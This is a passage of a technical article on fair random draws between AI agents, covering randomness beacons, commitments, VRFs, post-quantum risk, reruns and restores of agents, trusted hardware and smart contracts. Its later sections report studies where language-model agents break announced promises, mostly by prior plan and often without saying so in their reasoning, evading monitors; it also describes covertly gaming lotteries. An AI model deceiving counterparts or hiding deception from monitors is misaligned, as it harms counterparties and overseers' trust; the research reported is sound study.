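An attacker with a single node can also become the last mover. If the threshold is 8 and the attacker knocks seven other nodes offline, the seven remaining honest nodes need the attacker's partial signature. They send the attacker theirs, so it learns the value first and decides when to release it, but it can't choose a different value. When enough nodes return, they produce the rounds they missed, as drand's *Concepts* explains. Agents should therefore wait for the round they named, however late it is, because switching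 to a later round would give the attacker a second draw.

### Collusion that leaves no trace

If eight members secretly combine their shares, the public record will look the same as if they had been honest, because each round has only one valid value. By contrast, an operator that manipulates RANDAO by withholding blocks leaves empty slots.

An agent that can foresee a beacon's values can benefit as much as one that can choose them. Suppose B has accomplices who tell it drand's future values. If B may propose the round, it can propose one that it will win. If A picks the round but B drafts the agreement, B can change the wording until the hash favours it. If A controls both the round and the wording, B can still decline every lottery that it would lose and fight for the machine instead. This strategy is worth 0.592 to B, the same as signing late, but B meets every deadline. A would see only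 that B turns down about 60% of A's offers and wins every lottery it accepts.

The members regularly replace their shares with new ones for the same key, so a thief can't combine a few old shares with a few new ones. But if $t$ members kept their shares from the same period, those shares are still enough to compute every value, because the key hasn't changed.

Whether so many organisations would risk their reputations depends on what they could gain, which is more than the value of one machine. Filecoin, a storage network, uses drand's values to choose who makes each block, according to League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*. Members who could predict those values could exploit Filecoin and every similar use at once.

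### An auditable quantum source: CURBy

The University of Colorado's beacon, CURBy, draws its randomness from a physical experiment called a Bell test, described by Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*. A source sends the two photons of an entangled pair to stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons travel, each station randomly picks one of two ways to measure its photon. It records the result before light could carry information about the other station's choice to it. Over many trials, the two stations' results are correlated in a way that results fixed in advance could not reproduce. The results must therefore be partly unpredictable, even if someone untrustworthy built the photon source.

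Three parties share the work:

1. The university publishes the rules it will use to analyse the data, and requests a run.
2. NIST carries out 15 million trials in about a minute. It posts a hash of the results and sends the results themselves to the university in private.
3. The university checks that they contain at least 820 bits of entropy and commits to using drand's next value as a seed.
4. When drand publishes the seed, the university uses it to condense the results into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits, which it publishes.

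Separate hash chains record the steps and include hashes from one another, so if a party altered its earlier records, they would no longer match the others' records.

In its first 40 days, in late 2023, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or 99.7%. Most failures came from software errors in the timing equipment. In normal operation, 95% of runs took between 207 and 328 seconds. The protocol's error is the probability that a run succeeds multiplied by how far its output is from uniform. Kavuri and colleagues bound this error by $2^{-64}$.

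The detectors work for only about 17 hours a day because their cooling equipment has to recycle, and a request made while it recycles takes about seven hours. Agents therefore can't agree to use the value produced at a set clock time, but they could agree to use the one from the first run that the university requests after a given time.

Outsiders can check the order of the steps and repeat the calculations, but they can't check that the photons existed. NIST's project page *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes the assurance from a Bell test as "internal", meaning that it is for those who operate the experiment. A laboratory that knew both stations' settings could invent results that pass the test. This alone wouldn't let it choose the output, because the seed comes later. To do that, it would also have to know drand's value in advance, so that it could keep inventing results until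 the output suited it.

Even when both laboratories are honest, they can learn the output shortly before anyone else, because they hold the results and can compute it as soon as drand publishes the seed. If the university then withheld the output, anyone checking the record would see an unfinished run but couldn't tell whether it was deliberate or caused by a fault.

| | Who could bias a value | Who could predict it | Who could stop it |
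|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | The operator | The operator, and anyone it tells | The operator |
| drand | Nobody, if the setup was honest | Any $t$ members | Any $n-t+1$ members |
| CURBy | A laboratory that can predict drand | A laboratory that can predict drand, or either laboratory shortly before publication | Either laboratory, or drand |

### Outsiders and the limit on two-party coins

Cleve's theorem rules out a strongly fair coin between two parties who have only their own random bits and each other's messages. A beacon doesn't contradict this, because it adds outsiders who are assumed not to collude with either party. If the operator of NIST's beacon secretly worked for one party, the other would in effect face a single opponent who controlled the coin. With drand, two agents who can't form an honest majority themselves rely on one among the 15 organisations that run the beacon.

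The agents can make this assumption safer by posting only a hash of their signed agreement before the round. An operator then can't tell which result would benefit whom, unless one of the agents tells it.

If A and B can count an abort as a loss, they can run their lottery without outsiders, using a version of Blum's flip. A beacon is more useful when connections are unreliable, since nobody has to send anything after signing, or when many agents need the same value.

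### Why a beacon can't give private advice

A beacon's value is a public signal, so in Chicken it can't give A and B the higher payoffs that private advice makes possible. Each agent could get a private number by hashing the value with its own secret, but the two numbers would be independent, so both agents could still dare at once. NIST also warns against using the beacon's values as secret keys, because everyone can read them.

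The agents still need a mediator or a joint computation to keep part of the draw secret, but a beacon can stop a mediator from choosing the draw. The mediator registers a key for a verifiable random function (VRF) before the round, applies the VRF to the beacon's value, and uses the output to draw the advice. It tells each player its own part and publishes the proof after the game so both players can check the draw. The mediator could still tell one player what it had advised the other.

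### If some current cryptography fails

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

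The statement names no algorithm, so it gives no grounds for concluding that any beacon or VRF is broken. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. He advised organisations to assume that anything based on RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Agents can prepare by working out what each of their tools depends on:

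| Tool | What has to stay hard | What a cheater could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-based commitment | Finding two inputs with the same hash, or recovering a hidden input | Change a committed value, or read it early |
| NIST's beacon | Forging a signature, and the same two hash problems | Publish false pulses in NIST's name |
| drand | Finding the secret key behind an elliptic-curve public key | Predict every future value |
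| VRF in *RFC 9381* | Finding the secret key behind an RSA or elliptic-curve public key | Predict another agent's outputs |

A broken signature scheme would do more harm to drand than to NIST's beacon. NIST's random bits come from hardware, and the signature only shows who published them. drand's values are hashes of signatures, so anyone who found the signing key could compute them all. CURBy's photon measurements would stay unpredictable even if drand's key leaked, provided the laboratories were honest.

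Breaking the cryptography later can't change a lottery that the agents have already settled. But somebody could record encrypted private advice now and decrypt it later, so agents who want their advice to stay secret have more reason to switch early.

NIST's first three post-quantum standards, published in 2024, include two signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. NIST's beacon could adopt either one without changing how it works. Neither can directly replace BLS or a VRF, because a signer can make many valid signatures for the same message. If agents used the hash of such a signature as a random value, the signer could keep generating signatures until one produced a value it wanted. Researchers have proposed post-quantum VRFs and threshold signatures, but the 2024 standards don't include either.

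For a fixed series of draws, hash-based commitments can provide much of what a VRF does without using RSA or elliptic curves. An agent picks a secret, hashes it 1,000 times and registers the final hash. It reveals the 999th hash for the first draw, the 998th for the second, and so on. The others check each value by hashing it once, and the agent can't substitute a different one. To get the agent's output for a draw, they hash the revealed value together with a public value that nobody could have known when the agent registered. As with a VRF, the agent can still refuse to reveal.

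## Can language-model agents carry out these protocols?

The protocols described so far assume that each participant can make unpredictable choices, keep them secret until it is time to reveal them, and follow the steps. A language model, the text-generating system behind most current AI agents, is bad at making unpredictable choices, but ordinary software can make them for it and handle the cryptography. It is harder to ensure that the agent honours the result and that its operator doesn't keep rerunning the agent until it gets a result the operator likes.

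### Asking a model to flip a coin

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, in a new conversation each time. When told to choose a named letter half the time, GPT-6 Luna chose it 84% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 63% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it 51% of the time, but it picked whichever letter came second in the prompt about two thirds of the time. When the probabilities were unequal, these three models almost always chose the likelier letter. A model asked to run the 60:40 lottery for the machine would therefore probably pick agent A every night.

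In another test, the models saw their own earlier choices. When asked for even odds, five of the six chose each letter about half the time, but only because they switched letters 80% to 99% of the time. An opponent who knew the last choice could usually predict the next one.

These biases are easy to exploit. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. An attack succeeds if it hits an uninspected server, so a random guard would let 75% of attacks through. An attacker who knew the model's habits would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models correctly interpreted the instruction to inspect at random, but they hardly ever chose some of the servers.

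Part of the bias seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of the small model OLMo 3 for a random digit. The raw version gave the digit 3 a probability of 13%, while the version trained to reason gave it 69%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, didn't remove the bias.

Language models also do poorly on random sampling tasks other than coin flips. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) set 448 sampling tasks and drew 100 answers for each. A model failed a task only if a statistical test gave near-certain evidence that its answers came from the wrong distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 15%.

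Better prompts help somewhat. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) showed older models flips of a coin with known odds and asked them to accept or reject each one, so that the accepted flips should match a different set of target odds. For Llama 3.1, this cut the average error from about 20 percentage points to 6. But somebody still has to supply the original flips, and an agent with a source of random flips can usually do without the model's judgement.

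### Why the agent should call a random-number generator

A commitment doesn't protect a value that others can guess. In Blum's telephone flip, Alice wins if the two bits match. If her agent picks 1 with probability 0.84, Bob can always announce 0 and win 84% of the time without breaking the commitment. If both agents run on the same model and follow the protocol honestly, Alice wins with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$.

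The long random string inside a hash commitment has the same weakness. If a model makes up the string, Bob can collect strings that the model tends to write and test them against the commitment.

Foster also offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, all six models used it almost every time, and their errors fell to about what chance alone would produce:

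| Model | Average error without the tool (percentage points) | With the tool | Expected from exact draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Having the tool didn't ensure that models randomized when the decision was left to them. Foster had them play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were symmetrical, but in only 7% when Foster doubled or quadrupled one of the prizes, although the equilibrium still required it to randomize. An opponent who learned the habits of Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron or Gemini could earn an estimated 4% to 14% more than in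 equilibrium, even when these models had the tool. Haiku and Luna showed no measurable weakness of this kind.

It is therefore safer for the agent's ordinary code, rather than the model, to draw the number, turn it into a bit, make the commitment and open it later. The code should use a cryptographic random number generator, because an observer can predict the future output of many general-purpose generators from their past output.

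### How the other side can check

In a joint draw, Alice only needs to check that Bob committed to his bit in time and opened the commitment correctly. She doesn't need to know how he chose the bit, because her own random bit keeps the result fair.

The other side does need proof when one agent makes the draw alone, as the server guard does. A log entry showing that a generator returned 0.31 is weak evidence, because the operator could have made ten calls and kept the best. The guard could instead register a key for a verifiable random function (VRF), then apply the function to a value that a public beacon publishes later. The guard would divide the output by four and use the remainder to pick the server. An attacker can't predict the choice without the key, and the guard can publish the proof after the inspection so the servers' owners can check it.

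### Reruns, copies and restored agents

Unlike a human, a software agent may have copies, and it may not remember losing a coin toss, because its operator can duplicate it or shut it down and restore it to an earlier state.

| What an operator can do | Defence | What the defence can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the agent after a bad result | Give each draw a number that works only once, and have both sides sign one transcript of it | Runs that finished before the agent signed anything |
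| Run copies that send different messages | Register one key, so that two signed versions of a message prove cheating | Copies that use other keys, or conflicting messages that nobody compares |
| Restore the agent to a state before the draw | Keep the latest draw number outside the agent | Whether an unfinished draw ended in a crash or a deliberate reset |
| Enter many agents | Register owners instead of agents | Owners who secretly work together |
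| Predict another agent's choices from its model and seed | Draw the value outside the model and keep it out of the prompt | A leaked value or a weak generator |

Reruns are most dangerous when one agent tosses the coin for everyone. An operator that can run the agent ten times and choose which result to report gets the bit it wants with probability $1 - 2^{-10}$, or 99.9%. In a joint draw, rerunning the agent privately before committing doesn't help the operator, because the other side's value is still hidden.

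An operator can quit a draw by restoring its agent to an earlier saved state. Suppose agent B commits and sees that it has lost, and its operator then replaces it with a copy saved that morning. The restored agent can truthfully report that it has no record of the draw. To guard against this, agent A must keep B's signed commitment, with the draw's number on it, and the rules must count the unfinished draw as a loss for B. Under such a rule, an honest agent that crashes during a draw also loses.

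Copies can also spoil a draw by accident. If an operator saves an agent together with the state of its random-number generator and starts two copies, both will draw the same random bit. When a protocol combines their bits with XOR, the two cancel out. If each copy includes its own name in the hash, the commitments will look different and nobody will notice that the bits are the same. Each copy should therefore get fresh randomness when it starts.

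Some proposed standards for agents include parts of these defences. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a message format for sealed-bid auctions between agents, in which each bidder commits to a bid before revealing it. The message revealing the bid must include the task's number, the bidder's identity and the random string used in the commitment. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a protocol that ties each session to one running instance of an agent and keeps the agent's private key in an isolated part of the system, so someone who steals a session token can't use it in another copy of the agent.

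Neither method stops an owner from registering more agents to get a better chance of winning the draw. Participants can avoid this by drawing among owners first, then letting the winning owner choose which of its agents gets the machine. Checking the agents' software doesn't reveal how many owners there are either. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system in which each agent's messages carry a cryptographic fingerprint of its full software configuration, but nine identical agents would have the same fingerprint whether they had one owner or nine.

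An opponent can sometimes predict an agent's choices without breaking in. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a random-number generator picks one. Someone who knows the model, the prompt, the settings and the generator's starting value, called the seed, can often reproduce the output exactly. Someone who has only the model and the prompt can still calculate the probabilities and guess the most likely output, which would be right more than two thirds of the time for the digit OLMo picks most often. A company that hosts the model can usually read the prompt, so agents should keep hidden values out of it, especially when the same company hosts both sides.

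### Promises that agents don't keep

Even a perfect draw needs a loser who accepts the result. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether language models do what they say they will. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. Every round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would tell the others.
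2. The agents announced their intended actions one after another.
3. Having seen all the announcements, each agent privately chose its real action.

Agents were free to break their announcements, and they were prompted to maximize their own outcome. How often they broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did in a game where the group's reward depended on whichever member worked least, but it did 62% of the time in a game where one member had to volunteer to give up some of its own payoff. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99%.

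Agents had planned most of the broken announcements in advance. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% followed a private plan to say one thing and do another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% of its broken announcements followed such a plan. Shi and colleagues note that a written plan may not reflect how the model actually decides. The prompt also asked agents separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

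The models also treated announcements differently. In the Diner's Dilemma, the agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones, but any one agent does better by ordering an expensive meal. When the others announced cheap meals, Llama tended to order one too. GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. A lone Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds and was larger when Llama announced last, because it then had more false announcements to act on.

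Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt anyone. In a group of five, the Llama agents nearly always announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones and earned almost the full 3 each.

In an earlier experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, 2026) assigned the models' announcements instead of letting the models write them. Nine models broke their assigned announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models usually didn't acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise, so a monitor that looks for talk of lying would miss much of this behaviour.

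These experiments involved announced intentions, not the results of a draw, and a model may be more likely to honour a coin toss that it agreed to. But the incentive to break the agreement is similar, since the loser of the lottery for the machine can still gain by fighting for it. Its promise to honour the draw provides little assurance unless there is a penalty for breaking it. Agents from different companies should also state which messages are binding and what happens to an agent that ignores them, because their models may make different assumptions.

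### Experiments with mediators and contracts

Language-model agents cooperate much more when a mechanism acts for them or changes their payoffs. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the agents' average payoff depended on what they had available:

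| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Playing repeatedly with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 |

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. This kind of mediator plays for every agent that delegates to it, rather than advising them, and follows a public rule that depends on how many delegate. An agent can't back out after delegating, so the mediator can reach outcomes that private advice can't. In Chicken, it could yield for both players if both delegate, which gives each a payoff of 4, and dare against a player who refuses. Neither player then gains by refusing. Weaker models benefited less, with GPT-4o averaging only 0.24 under mediation.

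*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a mediator that gives private, correlated advice. It used 1,535 stories about risks such as military escalation, each built on a simple two-player game. Across six models, the mediator raised the share of choices that were best for the group from 62% to about 93%.

Some of this gain may come from the test's design. The researchers added each mechanism by changing the prompt, so the models read a description of an institution instead of interacting with one. The score also counts choices that are best for the group, so it doesn't show whether an agent would follow advice that leaves it worse off than its rival.

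Contracts raised the share of Chicken games that ended in a crash from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. When models learned that the other side would swerve, they often drove straight. Every player in Chicken has this temptation, so a contract has to bind both players, and each has to understand that it is bound.

Agents may need a particular kind of training to learn to use a mediator's signal. Sampat (2026), in *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, trained small neural networks, not language models, to play games with private signals. Networks that learned by comparing their payoff with that of the best single action ignored the signals. Networks learned to follow the signals only when the training measured what they could gain by disobeying each one, which is also how a correlated equilibrium is defined.

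None of these experiments lets an agent bias the draw, predict it or quit on seeing that it has lost. *Trilemma* (2026) comes closest, in a simulated workplace where agents represent colleagues who disagree. A message mentioned a coin flip or drawing lots in 11 of 80 runs, but the agents flipped a coin in only two. In one of those two runs, an agent that had promised to abide by the coin lost and accepted the result. More often, an agent refused the flip because it risked the outcome it wanted to avoid. In another run, the agents argued over the rule for the coin. One reinterpreted which message counted as the first after a deadline, and two others checked the timestamps. Signing the exact rule in advance would have prevented that argument.

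### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. The hardware can also sign a statement of which program is running there, and anyone can check the statement from a distance. Engineers call this remote attestation. For a draw, it could work like this:

1. Both sides inspect a short program that draws a random number, announces the winner and signs the result, and each computes the program's hash.
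2. The operator starts the program in the isolated part of its processor. The program creates its signing key there, so the operator never sees it.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and the public key.
4. The other side checks the statement and accepts only results signed with that key.

The same kind of program could act as a mediator, drawing a pair of actions and encrypting each player's part separately.

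It is better to put this small program in the protected area than the whole agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that attestation shows which code is running, but this helps only if the verifier knows what that code does. A company may not want to publish its agent, but it has no reason to hide a program that draws a number. Many agents also send their prompts to a model on another company's computers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that none of trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs or repeating the computation is enough to verify such agents today.

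Attested hardware stops an operator from changing the program, but the operator still controls the electricity and the network. It can switch the machine off, delay messages or restart the program. An operator that sees a losing result before the other side does can discard the result and blame a fault. It may also be able to restore old saved data, unless the program checks a counter kept elsewhere.

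A reliable clock could help stop a participant from quitting when it dislikes the result. Suppose both sides have trusted hardware. One device flips a coin and sends the encrypted result to the other, and neither device shows the result to its operator until noon. If the message doesn't arrive by noon, the second device flips its own coin. An operator would have to block the message before knowing the result, so blocking gains it nothing. This fails if an operator can speed up its device's clock or read the result early.

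Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker. The maker vouches for the keys that sign the statements, so it could certify a device that isn't actually isolated. A thief who extracted such a key from one chip could also pass off an unprotected device as an isolated one. The participants can reduce this risk by combining values from two makers' devices through commit-reveal, as they would with two beacons, though either device could still fail to reveal its value.

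### Putting the prize out of reach

A smart contract can bind an agent without inspecting how the agent works. Deposits make it expensive to break a promise, but it is often simpler to put the prize itself in the contract before the draw. The contract names a future beacon round, checks the beacon's signature on the value and releases the prize to the winner. The losing agent doesn't have to do anything, and its operator can't change the result by rerunning, copying or deleting it, as long as the only thing anyone must send after the deadline is the beacon's value, which anyone can submit.

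The agents still have to check who can change the contract, since some developers keep a key that lets them replace its code. The computers that run the blockchain can also delay a message, so the deadline for claiming the prize should leave plenty of time.

A contract can only transfer what it holds, such as money or a digital pass that the machine's scheduler accepts. If the losing agent also has an administrator's password, it can still start its own job and crash the winner's, so the machine's owner would have to take that password away before the draw.
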